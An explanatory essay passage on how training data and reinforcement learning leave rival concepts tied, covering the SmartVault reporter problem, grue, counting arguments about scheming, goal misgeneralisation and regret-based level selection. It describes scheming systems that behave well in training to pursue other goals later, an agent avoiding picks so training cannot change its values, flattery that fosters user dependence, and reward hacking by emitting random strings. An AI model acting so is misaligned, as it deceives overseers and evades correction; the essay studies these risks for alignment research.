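A preference for simplicity resolves a tie correctly when the intended concept is simpler than its rivals. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues expect that, for human values, the intended concept will usually be more complex. Following human values properly may require many rules, exceptions and fine moral distinctions, while a rough strategy that satisfies the instructions in most training cases could be much simpler. They add that developers often shrink finished models to run on phones or robots, trading some accuracy for lower complexity, which could make the problem worse.

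But a rival concept can also be more complicated than the intended one. In Marty and colleagues' experiment, the watermark was harder to learn than the digit, so the preference for simplicity favoured the intended concept until there was enough data to make memorising the patterns worthwhile.

In the SmartVault example that Christiano and colleagues examine, the direct translator reports where the diamond is, and the human simulator reports where a human would believe it to be. With error-free labels, the two fit equally well, so even a small added penalty could decide between them. They propose five penalties and, for each, look for a case in which it would fail.

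**Complexity.** The human simulator needs a complete model of how humans reason about the world. Its complexity depends only on that model, which has a fixed size. The direct translator seems simpler because it needs only a definition of each human concept in the predictor's terms, but it may become more complex as the predictor grows. For example, if the predictor represents a room as physical fields, the translator has to relate fields to atoms, atoms to molecules, and molecules to bodies before it can count the people in the room. With enough such layers, translating becomes more complex than simulating a human.

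Favoring reporters that use less computation time might select the direct translator, because it can reuse the predictor's work, while the human simulator has to reason from the video to a conclusion for every question. But looking up an answer in a very large predictor may also be slow, and the training questions may not require much human reasoning. Very hard questions may not help either, because both reporters could fail on them, for example when the answer depends on breaking a code. Christiano and colleagues consider this counterexample less conclusive and think that a clever choice of training questions might still give the direct translator an advantage.

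**Use of late results.** A penalty could count all the computation needed to produce the values a reporter uses. This could favor the direct translator, because the predictor works out what happens in the vault before what the camera will show. If a thief hides the theft behind a screen that later rips, the direct translator can answer as soon as the predictor has represented the theft, while the human simulator also needs the later result of whether the rip will appear on camera. The penalty fails if the thief disables the camera first and steals the diamond later. Once the camera is showing a false picture, it is already clear what a human will believe, but not yet whether the theft will happen. A reporter can then use less computation by immediately answering that the diamond is still there.

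**Working with many predictors.** A direct translator is specific to one predictor and would give nonsense if that predictor's internal variables changed. The human simulator needs only the video and the actions, so it would work with many predictors, and a penalty for doing so would count against it. But a human simulator could avoid the penalty by checking a few details of the predictor and giving nonsense if they are not as expected. The check adds little complexity if the predictor has a short description, as a model of physics might if the same laws apply to every atom.

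Humans could check a reporter for inconsistency by comparing its answers across many situations. If it reports tampering in one scenario but not in an almost identical one where the tampering is harder to see, it is probably simulating a human. However, a reporter might learn to give false answers that are consistent. Christiano and colleagues suspect that this is always possible and sometimes easy, but they call their argument "very far from watertight".

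The counterexamples show that each penalty could fail, but they don't show that it usually would. Most of them rely on the same idea, that the penalty for simulating a human is roughly fixed while the penalty for translation can rise with the size of the predictor. If that is right, a penalty that works on today's systems could stop working on more capable ones.

This depends on whether larger predictors use concepts less like human ones, which is uncertain. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues mention that larger models may converge on simpler, shared representations, in which case the translation into human concepts might stay short. Pretraining also complicates the comparison, because a model that has learned from a lot of human writing may already represent both what is true and what people tend to believe, so either reporter could be easy to learn.

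In principle, Marty and colleagues' method could measure whether the truth or human belief is easier to learn. A researcher would train one reporter on data where only the truth predicts the labels and another on data where only human belief does, then compare how quickly the two reporters learn. For the SmartVault, the first dataset would have to include correctly labelled thefts that fool human observers. The designers lack such examples, and if they had enough, they could train the reporter on them directly.

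## If data leave so much open, why do networks generalise as well as they do?

Trained networks do well on new inputs because training favours simple rules among the many that fit the data, and simple rules describe much of the real world. This success raises a serious objection to the argument from equal loss, that the argument proves too much. Infinitely many rules fit any finite set of examples. If that alone were a reason to expect a network to learn the wrong one, we should expect every network to fail on new photographs, and most don't.

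### Grue emeralds and free lunches

The philosopher Nelson Goodman gave the best-known example of the problem in 1955. Suppose people have examined 1,000 emeralds and found them all green. This seems to be good evidence that all emeralds are green. Goodman invented the word "grue" to show the difficulty. The university handout *Goodman's new riddle of induction* defines an object as grue if it is green and someone has observed it before now, or if it is blue and nobody has. All 1,000 emeralds therefore also fit the rule "all emeralds are grue", which implies that the next emerald will be blue.

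The case for dismissing "grue" because its definition mentions a time depends on the language we start from. Let "bleen" be "grue" with the two colours swapped. Someone who grew up speaking of grue and bleen would have to mention a time to define "green", which would mean grue for things people have already observed and bleen for everything else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* (2014) concludes that learning from examples requires distinguishing "projectible" predicates, which we can extend to new cases, from the rest.

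Norton (2003) points out in *How the Formal Equivalence of Grue and Green Defeats What is New* that the riddle needs a perfect symmetry between the two vocabularies, so that any evidence for green counts equally for grue. A neural network lacks this symmetry. For example, an image classifier can compute greenness directly from the pixels, but to compute grueness it would also need to know whether anyone had seen the emerald before.

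Machine learning has its own version of the riddle, the *no-free-lunch theorems*. Suppose a tomato is either red or not, soft or firm, and large or small. That makes eight kinds of tomato and 2⁸ = 256 ways to label them ripe or unripe. After a learner has seen the labels of six kinds, four labellings remain possible. Whatever it predicts for the other two kinds, it gets both right in one of the four labellings, one right in two, and neither in the last, so it averages 50%, the same as guessing. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) describes the general result, which Wolpert and Schaffer proved in the 1990s. Averaged over all possible yes-or-no problems, every learner scores 50% on examples it hasn't seen.

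The theorem gives every labelling equal weight, and almost all labellings are noise. Any given program can shorten at most about one in a million random strings of 0s and 1s by 21 bits or more. Real labels are far more regular. Goldblum and colleagues used trained networks to compress the labels of ordinary datasets well below the length needed for random labels. They also turned rows from tables on subjects such as airline delays into small images and gave them to networks designed for photographs. The networks still did better on the true labels than on random ones.

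A preference for simple rules explains how a network can do well on new examples of the same problem. Goldblum and colleagues distinguish this from performance on off-distribution inputs, where a model may still fail. The preference helps against grue, but it doesn't rule out redness, which is also a simple rule.

### The counting argument

*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) raises the objection against a claim about *scheming*. A scheming system behaves well in training so that it can pursue other goals later. Joe Carlsmith's report on scheming describes a counting argument for expecting this. Many different goals would give a system a reason to scheme, while only fairly specific goals would make it score well without scheming. More of the possible high-scoring systems are therefore schemers, and we should expect training to produce one.

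Belrose and Pope reply that an argument of the same form would prove that networks only memorise. Their example is a network that learned to add two numbers of up to four digits. There are 100 million possible pairs and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of ways to assign a sum to every pair is

19,999^(100,000,000) ≈ 10^(430,100,828)

The training data fix the answers for 992 pairs. About 10^(430,096,561) assignments fit the data perfectly, and almost all of them give wrong answers for nearly all the remaining pairs. Yet networks trained on this problem generalise to new pairs.

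Networks can represent the bad assignments, as shown by an experiment by Tom Goldstein and colleagues that Belrose and Pope cite. Goldstein's team added a term to the loss that rewarded a network for mistakes on a separate set of examples. The resulting "poisoned" networks were almost perfect on the training data but scored below 53% on new examples, where guessing would give 50%. Ordinary training reached 98.5%. The bad solutions were often close to the good one in parameter space, but ordinary training avoided them.

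Belrose and Pope trace the mistake to the *principle of indifference*, the rule that we should give every possible outcome the same probability unless we have a reason to favour some. But the probabilities this gives depend on how we describe the outcomes. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, in which we draw an equilateral triangle with its corners on a circle, then draw a random straight line across the circle. How likely is the line to be longer than a side of the triangle?

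| How we pick the line | Probability that it is longer |
|---|---|
| Two random points on the circle, joined up | 1/3 |
| A random point on a radius, with the line at right angles to it | 1/2 |
| A random point inside the circle, as the line's midpoint | 1/4 |

Each method spreads probability evenly over a different quantity, so the question has no single answer until we know how someone will pick the line. For a network, training selects the goal, so a count of possible goals is useful only if it reflects how training selects among them.

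This is a good objection to any inference from "most of the objectives that fit are wrong" to "training will probably produce a wrong one", including the version in Hubinger and colleagues' paper on mesa-optimizers. It doesn't affect the argument from equal loss, which doesn't rely on counting how many objectives fit.

Belrose and Pope go further and put the probability that scheming will emerge spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. Refuting one argument for scheming can't justify such a low figure. That would take evidence about inductive bias, which they only sketch. For example, they note that networks favour functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change a little, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour sharply in response to subtle cues.

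### Counting parameter settings instead

The main reply to the memorisation example is that we should count parameter settings, because training selects among those and a great many settings can produce the same answers. In a comment on Belrose and Pope's essay, Steven Byrnes argues, following Hubinger, that a simple rule leaves more parameters free to take any value.

Suppose a network's parameters amount to 1,000 bits. A general rule for addition uses 200 of them, and a stored list of the training answers uses 700. The remaining bits can take any value, so 2^800 settings implement the general rule, while 2^300 implement the list together with some arbitrary behaviour on other inputs. By this count, networks should generalise, because 2^500 times as many settings implement the general rule, even though it is a single function and a vast number of functions are compatible with the list.

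Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, tried to measure this effect by estimating the probability that random starting weights would give a network that behaves almost exactly like a particular trained one. For a language model with 31 million parameters, their estimate was about one in 10^(360,000,000). They then compared an ordinary image classifier with a poisoned one. By the end of training, the poisoned classifier had the lower probability, which fits the idea that solutions that generalise badly take up less of the weight space. For much of training, however, its probability was higher, and Scherlis and Belrose don't know how close their estimates are to the true values.

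Byrnes argues that the corrected count still predicts wrong goals. A capable network might store its goal in a separate place, where specifying helpfulness takes, say, 20 bits. If training doesn't constrain those bits, only about one in a million of their possible settings (1/2²⁰) specifies helpfulness, and the rest specify something arbitrary.

The argument depends mostly on that "if". Training normally constrains a system's goal, because a system that pursues the wrong thing scores badly. Byrnes replies that a system able to scheme would give the right answers in training whatever its goal was. He accepts that if scheming is ruled out for other reasons, counting arguments provide negligible evidence of doom. Belrose and Pope also doubt that training would produce a separate place for goals, since a network that could serve any goal would have to keep a lot of information that its actual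 task never uses.

A weaker version of the argument survives these objections. If many kinds of goal are compatible with good training performance, and we know little about which ones training favours, it seems rash to be confident of getting the intended one. A commenter on *Counting arguments in AI safety* adds that minds with friendly goals make up a tiny share of almost any space of possible minds, unless someone builds very specific information into that space. The post's author replies that hardly any of the DNA sequences that could produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, yet evolution produces legs easily. The author still grants that counting provides some evidence, but less of it the further the count is from how training works.

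That seems right, since training on human writing and human feedback puts very specific information into a network. How far this constrains the network's goals is an empirical question that counting possible minds cannot settle.

### What a good test score leaves open

Inductive bias can lead a network to apply a sensible rule to inputs outside the training distribution, but not reliably. *Position: Understanding LLMs Requires More Than Statistical Generalization* (Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates this with a tiny artificial language defined by two rules. Each string has as many a's as b's, and no a comes after a b, as in "aabb".

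After training a small transformer on such strings, they gave it openings that already broke the second rule, such as "abaa", and checked whether its completions still followed the first rule by having equal numbers of each letter. They did so 43.7% of the time, averaged over 20 runs, compared with zero before training. The researchers also trained two other versions with an extra term in the loss, one using helpful examples and the other misleading ones. All three versions reached the same minimal test loss but differed widely in how often they produced equal numbers of each letter.

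This behaviour did not affect the loss, so Reizinger and colleagues attribute the 43.7% to inductive bias. The network extended a sensible rule to inputs absent from its training data, which a learner that chose evenly among all the rules that fit that data would almost never do. But it did so less than half the time, and its excellent test score would not have predicted how often.

A discussion of Belrose and Pope's essay cites a case closer to learning a goal. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on video game levels in which a coin was always at the right-hand edge, and the agent learned to go right instead of collecting the coin. Moving the coin in a couple of per cent of the training levels fixed this, although astronomically many bizarre rules would also have fitted the new levels. A preference for simplicity seems to exclude the bizarre rules well, but "go right" is also simple,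 and only the levels with the moved coin excluded it.

### Are goals different from abilities?

Many alignment researchers accept that abilities generalise well but expect goals to generalise less well. One reason they give is that almost any task rewards competence. If developers meant to train a model on weather records but used the Spanish Wikipedia by mistake, the model would be worse at weather than intended but would still learn a great deal. Even a system that cheats on a well-designed test may have to become more skilful to do it. By contrast, training pushes a system towards human values only where the designers have rewarded the right thing, and mistakes in the rewards can directly favour competing values.

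The other reason, which develops Yudkowsky's contrast between beliefs and goals, is that a capable system can repair its own factual errors. Suppose that most of the logarithm problems in a model's training data had answers beginning with 2, and the model learned to start its answers that way. Asked for the natural logarithm of 50, it writes 2.912 instead of 3.912. It then uses the number to simulate a bridge in a storm, and the results make no sense. To find the fault, the model raises e to the power 2.912 and gets about 18.4 instead of 50. It corrects the answer, and may rely less on the habit next time. It can do this without a human trainer because the error interfered with what it was trying to do.

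Suppose that developers train a system to be nice, but the people who rate its answers give slightly higher scores to flattery. The system ends up valuing things that seem nice and also, where it can, making people psychologically dependent on it. If it later notices this second desire, it may treat it as a mistake. But wanting people to depend on it doesn't make any simulation fail, so the system can judge the desire only by its other desires. It might drop the flattery, drop the niceness, or merge the two into some new trait.

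People show the same pattern. The rush of adrenaline that helped our ancestors escape from predators can ruin an exam, so students try to stay calm. By contrast, few people who use contraception think their desire for sex is faulty.

### Does the difference make wrong goals likely?

The asymmetry shows that a wrong goal would last, but not that training is likely to produce one. Suppose that training leaves a certain factual error in 30% of systems and a certain wrong goal in another 30%. If systems repair nine in ten of the factual errors and none of the wrong goals, 3% end up with the factual error and 30% with the wrong goal. But if training produces the wrong goal in only one system in 10,000, the lack of repair hardly matters. The flattery example assumes that the system already has the wrong goal. It is also a structural conflict rather than a tie, because flattery scored better than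 niceness alone.

Correcting factual errors has limits too. The logarithm error came to light because the model used the answer and could detect that the result was wrong. A false belief that never interferes with what the system is trying to do can last as long as a wrong goal. If the developers don't update the model's weights after release, a correction may last only until the task ends.

Goals do get some correction from outside. A comment on *Will capabilities generalise more* suggests that the relevant feedback is whatever designers look at to judge a system by their own standards. If developers notice that users have become dependent on a chatbot, they can retrain it. This check is weaker than the one a failing simulation provides for arithmetic. It works only if people who can change the system can see the bad behaviour, and it is weaker still if the system pursues its goal by looking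 good to those people.

There is also evidence that more than raw ability generalises. The same discussion of Belrose and Pope's essay notes that language models whose instruction training was in English also follow instructions in other languages. "Follow the user's instructions" and "follow the user's instructions if they are in English" fit that training equally well, but the models learned something closer to the first. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* gives a broader reason for reassurance. Image classifiers don't see as humans do and can be fooled by changes too small for a human to notice, yet they may still be reliable enough to use. Similarly, a system with many strange drives might go on behaving well, as current systems mostly do. This expectation is reasonable in situations like those where people have already observed such systems, but weaker where a more capable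 system has options that no earlier one had.

A defender's best answer is that a system may come to want its goals corrected. Suppose its main aim is to do what its designers want. What they want is a matter of fact, so the system can investigate it by asking them or reading what they have written. If it finds that it enjoys making people dependent and learns that its designers object, it has a reason to treat that desire as an error, just as the model in the bridge example had a reason to distrust its logarithm. If training got this one aim right, it would not have to get every other value right, because the system could correct many of its mistaken values by learning what its designers want.

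Those who stress the asymmetry accept that this is possible, but reply that training must first instil the corrective aim cleanly enough for it to outweigh the others. There are also alternatives to that aim. A system could aim at what its designers want or at what they will approve of, and both aims lead to the same behaviour whenever the designers understand what the system has done.

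## Which distinctions between concepts does reinforcement learning test?

Reinforcement learning tests the difference between two concepts only in situations the agent encounters during training. In supervised training, the designers choose the examples regardless of what the network does, but in reinforcement learning the agent's own actions produce most of the data. An agent that relies on the wrong concept may therefore never encounter the cases that would expose the mistake.

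### How a policy learns from its own actions

In each episode, such as one maze or one answer to a question, the agent chooses actions according to its policy and receives a reward. Data that the current policy produces are called *on-policy*. Each update changes the policy, and so changes the data for the next update.

Training compares each action with what the policy usually earns. The difference is the action's *advantage*:

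A(s, a) = expected reward after action a in situation s − expected reward from s under the current policy

Both terms count all the reward still to come. Suppose a robot earns 1 for picking a ripe tomato and 0 for picking an unripe one, and its picks earn 0.6 on average. Picking a ripe tomato then has an advantage of 0.4, and picking an unripe one −0.6.

The policy gradient is the direction in which changing the parameters raises the expected reward fastest. It is proportional to

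average of [A(s, a) × gradient of log π(a | s)]

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gives to action a in situation s, and the average runs over the situations that the current policy reaches and the actions it takes there. The formula becomes simpler for a policy that stores a separate score for each action in each situation and makes each probability proportional to e raised to the score (a softmax). For such a policy, *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) gives a slope for each score that is proportional to

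d(s) × π(a | s) × A(s, a)

where d(s) is the share of its time that the agent spends in situation s, with later steps counting for less. If the agent never meets a disagreement between two concepts, d(s) is zero there and the disagreement adds nothing to the update, however much reward the right action would earn. The agent also learns nothing about the right action if it reaches the situation but never tries that action, because π(a | s) is then zero.

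A neural network uses the same weights in many situations, so training can change what an agent would do in a maze it never enters. But the agent gets no reward from that maze, so training doesn't test the change.

Suppose that a disagreement comes up once in a million episodes on average. The chance that a million episodes miss it altogether is

(1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.37

If a situation occurs in about one in a million episodes, training needs about three million episodes to have a 95% chance of including it at least once, and a single occurrence contributes only one small update among millions.

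The agent's own choices can make a disagreement much rarer than this. An agent that must pick the right one of four actions 20 times in a row succeeds about once in 1.1 trillion attempts if it picks at random. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* proves a related result: in a long chain of situations with a reward only at the end, even the exact gradient shrinks exponentially with the length of the chain, although the policy is far from optimal. A gradient close to zero can therefore mean that the policy is nearly optimal, or that the agent rarely reaches the situations where it could do better.

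The same paper proves that gradient ascent on separate scores eventually reaches the best policy if every situation has some chance of being the starting point. Designers can sometimes arrange this in a small simulated maze, but they can hardly do so for an agent that works in the real world.

### When every attempt earns the same reward

Developers often train language models with methods that compare several attempts at the same prompt. In the best-known one, GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), the advantage of an attempt with reward R is

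A = (R − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the rewards in the group

If one attempt in a group of 16 earns 1 and the rest earn 0, the success has an advantage of 3.87 and each failure has −0.26. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) gives the general rule that a success's advantage is proportional to the square root of the number of failures per success. A rare success therefore has a large effect once the model produces it.

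If all 16 attempts earn the same reward, each reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero. *ExTra* (2026) proves that the reward then has no effect on the update. Only a separate penalty for moving away from the starting model, if the developers use one, can still change the model.

This means that training can leave two concepts tied even on a prompt that separates them perfectly. Suppose a model follows a rival concept in all 16 attempts at a prompt where the intended concept calls for something else. Every attempt is correctly scored as wrong, but because the rewards are identical, the update is zero. If the model follows the intended concept once in 1,000 attempts, only about 1.6% of groups of 16 contain a success. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) uses the share of prompts with mixed rewards to measure how much of the training data the model can learn from.

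*Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) proposes a simple repair: give every success an advantage of 1 and every failure −1, whatever the rest of the group earned. A group of failures then makes the model less likely to repeat them, but doesn't show it what to do instead. On average this does push up the chance of a success, but for a softmax the size of that push is roughly proportional to the chance itself, so it is tiny when the chance is one in a million.

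### Mistakes the agent meets and mistakes it avoids

If the tomato-picking robot relies on redness, it picks whatever looks red and leaves everything else, so it encounters only one of the two kinds of disagreement.

| | Looks red | Doesn't look red |
|---|---|---|
| Picking earns 1 | Ripe red tomato: the robot picks it and earns the reward | Ripe yellow tomato: the robot leaves it and never learns what it would have earned |
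| Picking earns 0 | Green tomato under a red lamp: the robot picks it, and the low reward corrects it | Green tomato in daylight: the robot leaves it, rightly |

The slope formula shows how uneven the correction is. Suppose the robot can pick one tomato from a plant that has one ripe red tomato, one green tomato under a red lamp and one ripe yellow tomato. It picks each of the two that look red 49.95% of the time and the yellow one 0.1% of the time, so its average reward is 0.5005.

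| Tomato | Probability | Advantage | Slope for its score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ripe red | 0.4995 | 0.4995 | 0.2495 |
| Green under a red lamp | 0.4995 | −0.5005 | −0.2500 |
| Ripe yellow | 0.001 | 0.4995 | 0.0005 |

Training corrects the mistake about the lamp 500 times as fast as the mistake about yellow tomatoes. Even if a yellow tomato earned a reward of 2, its slope would be only 0.0015. Once the robot has learned to avoid the lamp, it earns nearly 1 on average, so a yellow tomato worth 1 has almost no advantage over that average. The robot may end up relying on something like "red in daylight", which earns full reward on this plant but fails in a greenhouse that grows only yellow varieties.

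The correction still requires the robot to sometimes make a pick that earns a different reward. If it picked the green tomato every time, its average reward would be 0, so the advantage of that pick would also be 0. The robot could not learn from the mistake, just as the language model could not learn from 16 identical failures.

An agent might also avoid a correction on purpose. Suppose it has come to value red tomatoes and can predict that picking yellow ones would lead training to change its values. It could then avoid the yellow ones to prevent the change. One objection is that such an agent could also predict the higher reward for picking a yellow tomato, and would pick it if it plans by predicted reward. The outcome depends on whether the agent chooses by the reward it expects or by the values it has already learned, which may differ from the reward.

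### What agents do with choices they never faced

Rewards leave many choices untested, but agents don't necessarily make those choices at random. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents in mazes that each contained one goal object with a fixed shape and colour, such as a red cross. Some agents trained on one goal, and others then trained on a second. In the main analysis of 108 agents, no training maze contained two objects, so rewards never depended on choosing one object over another.

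The researchers then put each agent in mazes with two objects, covering 276 pairs, and recorded which object it reached first. The choices were fairly consistent. A single score per object, fitted to some of the pairs, correctly predicted the object an agent more often reached first for 90% of the other pairs. The choices generally depended more on shape than colour. Agents also continued to favour features of their first goal after a second stage of training in which those features earned no reward.

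Brown and Young explain the pattern with a small model in which each feature has its own learning speed. In a simplified case of their model, with an agent that starts with no preferences and doesn't confuse features with each other, an object that shares only the goal's shape gets this fraction of the goal's value:

a²/(a² + b²)

Here a is the strength of shape and b is the strength of colour. The same formula gave redness's share of the output in the earlier tomato calculation. So when training doesn't test the difference between two concepts, which one the network uses seems to depend on much the same things in reinforcement learning as in supervised learning, namely what the network learns most easily and what it learned before. The evidence comes from one kind of network in one kind of maze, with one random seed per training run.

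### Exploration in language models

Exploration means trying actions that the policy currently rates as poor. In language models, it comes mainly from the randomness in the model's choice of each word, according to the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026). The model is therefore unlikely to try an answer to which it assigns a very low probability.

To measure how much this matters, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, 2026) rewarded models only for producing one particular line from a film. The table shows how often each model produced the line before and after training.

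| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% |

The models differ in other ways, but Clay and colleagues also changed the starting probability within each model. After they taught Qwen3-8B to produce the line 42.8% of the time, reinforcement learning raised this to 100%. After they trained all four models to avoid the line, each produced it 0% of the time and stayed at 0% during reinforcement learning. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in theory, that later training can succeed only if the pretrained model already assigns enough probability to good answers.

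Partial credit can help. On a competition mathematics problem, a model that began with 3.9% correct answers reached 10.2% when the reward depended on the final answer alone, and 92.2% with credit for five intermediate steps. Clay and colleagues conclude that sparse rewards are the limit and that reinforcement learning itself can teach new behaviour. Their evidence is strongest for behaviour that is rare at the start. A model they had trained to avoid the right answer learned to earn much of the partial credit but still gave no correct answers in 128 attempts.

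To give partial credit, designers must also know which steps lead to the goal. This is often possible for a mathematics problem with a known solution, but it is much harder when nobody has thought of the rival concept, because then nobody knows which behaviour should receive credit.

Another approach is to start attempts from the middle of an earlier one. In an example from *Deep Dense Exploration for LLM Reinforcement Learning via Pivot-Driven Resampling* (2026), this raises the chance of reaching a rare state from 3.2% to 8% per attempt. Two such attempts reach the state about 15% of the time and eight reach it about 49% of the time, so it helps to concentrate many attempts on a few promising points. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) argues for rewarding novel and diverse behaviour directly, though it finds it unclear which older exploration methods will work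 at the scale of modern models. All this work aims mainly to solve harder problems. Wider exploration will separate two concepts only if it happens to reach a case where they disagree and the reward there is right.

### When the reward is the flawed measure

So far the reward has favoured the intended concept wherever the two concepts disagreed. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) distinguishes goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent pursues a goal that conflicts with the one its training encoded, from reward hacking, in which the agent does well on a measure that differs from what the designers want. When the measure is flawed, exploration makes reward hacking worse.

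Suppose a camera awards the robot points for redness when it is meant to reward ripeness. A robot that relies on ripeness now loses points on yellow tomatoes, and if it tries a green tomato under a red lamp, it earns a point and becomes more likely to do so again. If it can move the lamps, training will favour moving them. Cases where redness and ripeness disagree then become common in the on-policy data, and the reward favours redness in each of them, so the two concepts are in structural conflict rather than tied.

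*Think Longer to Explore Deeper* (2026) tried to encourage a model to explore more distinct ideas while reasoning by rewarding it for the number of distinct states in its text. The count rose sharply at first, but then the model began to write random strings of characters and irrelevant mathematical symbols, which raised the count without adding ideas. Rewarding longer reasoning while penalising repetition gave steadier results.

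### Learning from other data

Training can also use *off-policy* data, which come from something other than the current policy. In imitation, the simplest case, the model learns to reproduce an expert's demonstrations, so the expert's behaviour determines which situations it sees. A human picker who takes yellow tomatoes would show the robot the case it avoids by itself, but demonstrations from a picker who works only in greenhouses with red varieties would not distinguish the two concepts. Demonstrations by a skilled picker also rarely show how to recover from the robot's own mistakes.

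The two sources of data can complement each other. When every attempt in a group is wrong, *EmoGavel* (2026) adds the known correct answer, so the group contains a success and the model learns from an answer it didn't produce. Here too, someone has to know the right answer.

When several solutions fit the task, on-policy training may also favour a different one from imitation. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found that reinforcement learning tends towards solutions whose answer probabilities stay close to those of the original model, while imitation can end up far away. The paper presents this as an advantage because the model forgets less of what it could do before. It would be a disadvantage if the original model relied on a rival concept, since the nearest solution would then probably rely on it too. The contrast between the two methods may be smaller than it first seemed,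 as *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) finds that imitation causes far less forgetting than earlier work reported. It also warns that training only for gains on the new task can cause severe forgetting.

Value-learning methods use past data more thoroughly than methods that raise the probability of actions that went well. They estimate the value of each action as the reward it brings plus the value of the best action available afterwards. Suppose an agent has taken three routes. It went from place 2 to place 3 and earned 10, from place 1 to place 4 and earned 5, and from place 1 through place 2 to place 5 and earned 1.

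A simple policy-gradient method compares the two routes that began at place 1, whose average reward is 3. The route through place 4 earned more than that and the route through place 2 earned less, so the method makes the agent more likely to go to place 4 and less likely to go to place 2. A value-learning method combines the routes. Going from place 2 to place 3 is worth 10, so going from place 1 to place 2 is also worth 10. The agent learns to go from place 1 to place 2 to place 3, a route it has never taken as a whole.

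A value network can even assign a high value to a single action that nobody has tried, but that estimate comes from how the network generalises. If the network has learned to value redness, it will give the yellow tomato a low value, and only a trial or a demonstration can correct that estimate.

### Choosing levels by regret

If designers can control which situations an agent trains on, they can look for those where it does badly. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies this for agents in small mazes, called levels. In most training levels, pursuing a *proxy goal*, such as going to the top left corner, is also the best way to pursue the true goal, such as reaching a piece of cheese. In a few *distinguishing levels*, the cheese is somewhere else.

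They first prove that ordinary training can miss the difference. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 and 1% of the training levels are distinguishing. An agent that pursues the proxy goal everywhere loses at most 0.01 in reward on average, so training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible score may return that agent. If 95% of the levels in later use are distinguishing, and the agent loses more than 0.5 in each by pursuing the proxy goal, it loses more than 0.475 on average.

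The alternative depends on *regret*, which is the best possible reward in a level minus the reward that the agent gets:

regret = best achievable reward − the agent's reward

*Minimax regret* training searches for the policy with the smallest worst-case regret. The agent that pursues the proxy goal has a regret above 0.5 in some distinguishing levels, so its worst-case regret is above 0.5 however rare those levels are. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy whose worst-case regret is within 0.01 of the minimum comes within 0.01 of the best reward on any mixture of the available levels. The proof assumes that the agent can see the whole level.

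The experiments tested the idea on three tasks, varying the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001% to 10%. In one task, the cheese was usually in the corner. In another, it was usually on a dish, and the proxy goal was to reach the dish. In the third, the agent used keys to open chests. Training levels usually had few keys and many chests, so an agent could learn to collect keys for their own sake.

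With ordinary training on randomly drawn levels, agents pursued the proxy goal unless distinguishing levels made up at least about 10% of the total in the corner and key tasks, or about 1% in the dish task. In the earlier coin video game, 2% was enough. Longer training helped only a little. In the dish task, agents improved slowly when the share was 0.1%, but at lower shares even 1.5 billion steps did not match what most regret-based methods achieved in 200 million.

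The regret-based methods keep a store of 4,096 levels with high estimated regret and train the agent on those. When 0.1% of levels are distinguishing, a random batch of 256 contains one about a quarter of the time. Once such a level is sampled, the agent does badly in it, so the level stays in the store and the agent can train on it many times. One method, ACCEL, also makes small changes to stored levels, which can turn one useful level into many. In the corner task, every regret-based method worked when 1% of levels were distinguishing, and some worked at lower shares. When ACCEL used the exact best reward for each level, it gave good results in all three tasks at every positive share tested, down to one level in 100,000.

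Computing the exact best reward required a separate program that solved each maze. The more practical version estimated it as the highest reward the agent had ever earned in that level. In the key task, an agent that collects too many keys seldom opens the chests quickly, so its highest reward is low and its estimated regret is small. With this estimate, ACCEL did worse than ordinary training. As with the robot that ignores yellow tomatoes, the method could not measure how much reward the agent lost by never doing the right thing.

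In the dish task, Abdel Sadek and colleagues had given the network six copies of the dish's position and only one of the cheese's. With a single copy of each, even ordinary training was fairly robust at small shares of distinguishing levels, so the number of these levels an agent needs depends on how available the rival concept is. They also tried choosing levels by low reward instead of high regret. In the corner task, about 80% of the levels stored this way were unsolvable under most training mixtures, and the agents did not learn to navigate well.

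These methods cannot make a distinguishing level more frequent if it never appears. When the training levels included none, ACCEL succeeded only if its changes to them could create some, for example by moving the cheese. The methods also assume that the reward is correct in those rare levels. If it is wrong, choosing levels by regret would train the agent on the wrong reward more often.

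## Does vast and varied data leave any ties?

Vast and varied data remove most ties but leave some important ones. More examples rule out a concept that disagrees with some of their labels, but not one that matches the labels because of how people produce them. For example, no number of labels will rule out "what the labeller believes" as an alternative to "what is true", because people label statements according to their beliefs.

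### How data remove accidental rivals

Suppose that a rival concept gives the wrong answer on a fraction q of the training distribution. A random sample of n examples then contains about n × q counterexamples to it, and the chance that the sample contains none is

(1 − q)ⁿ ≈ e^(−nq)

If redness gives the wrong answer for one tomato in 10,000, the numbers are as follows.

| Photographs | Expected counterexamples | Chance of none |
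|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 37% |
| 100,000 | 10 | 0.005% |
| 1 billion | 100,000 | practically zero |

The same reasoning works for a huge number of rivals at once. Fewer than 2^1001 rules have a description of 1,000 bits or less. Suppose that every one of them is a rival and fails on at least one example in 1,000. The expected number that fit a million examples perfectly is then at most

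2^1001 × 0.999^1,000,000 ≈ 10^(−133)

So a million examples would almost certainly expose them all.

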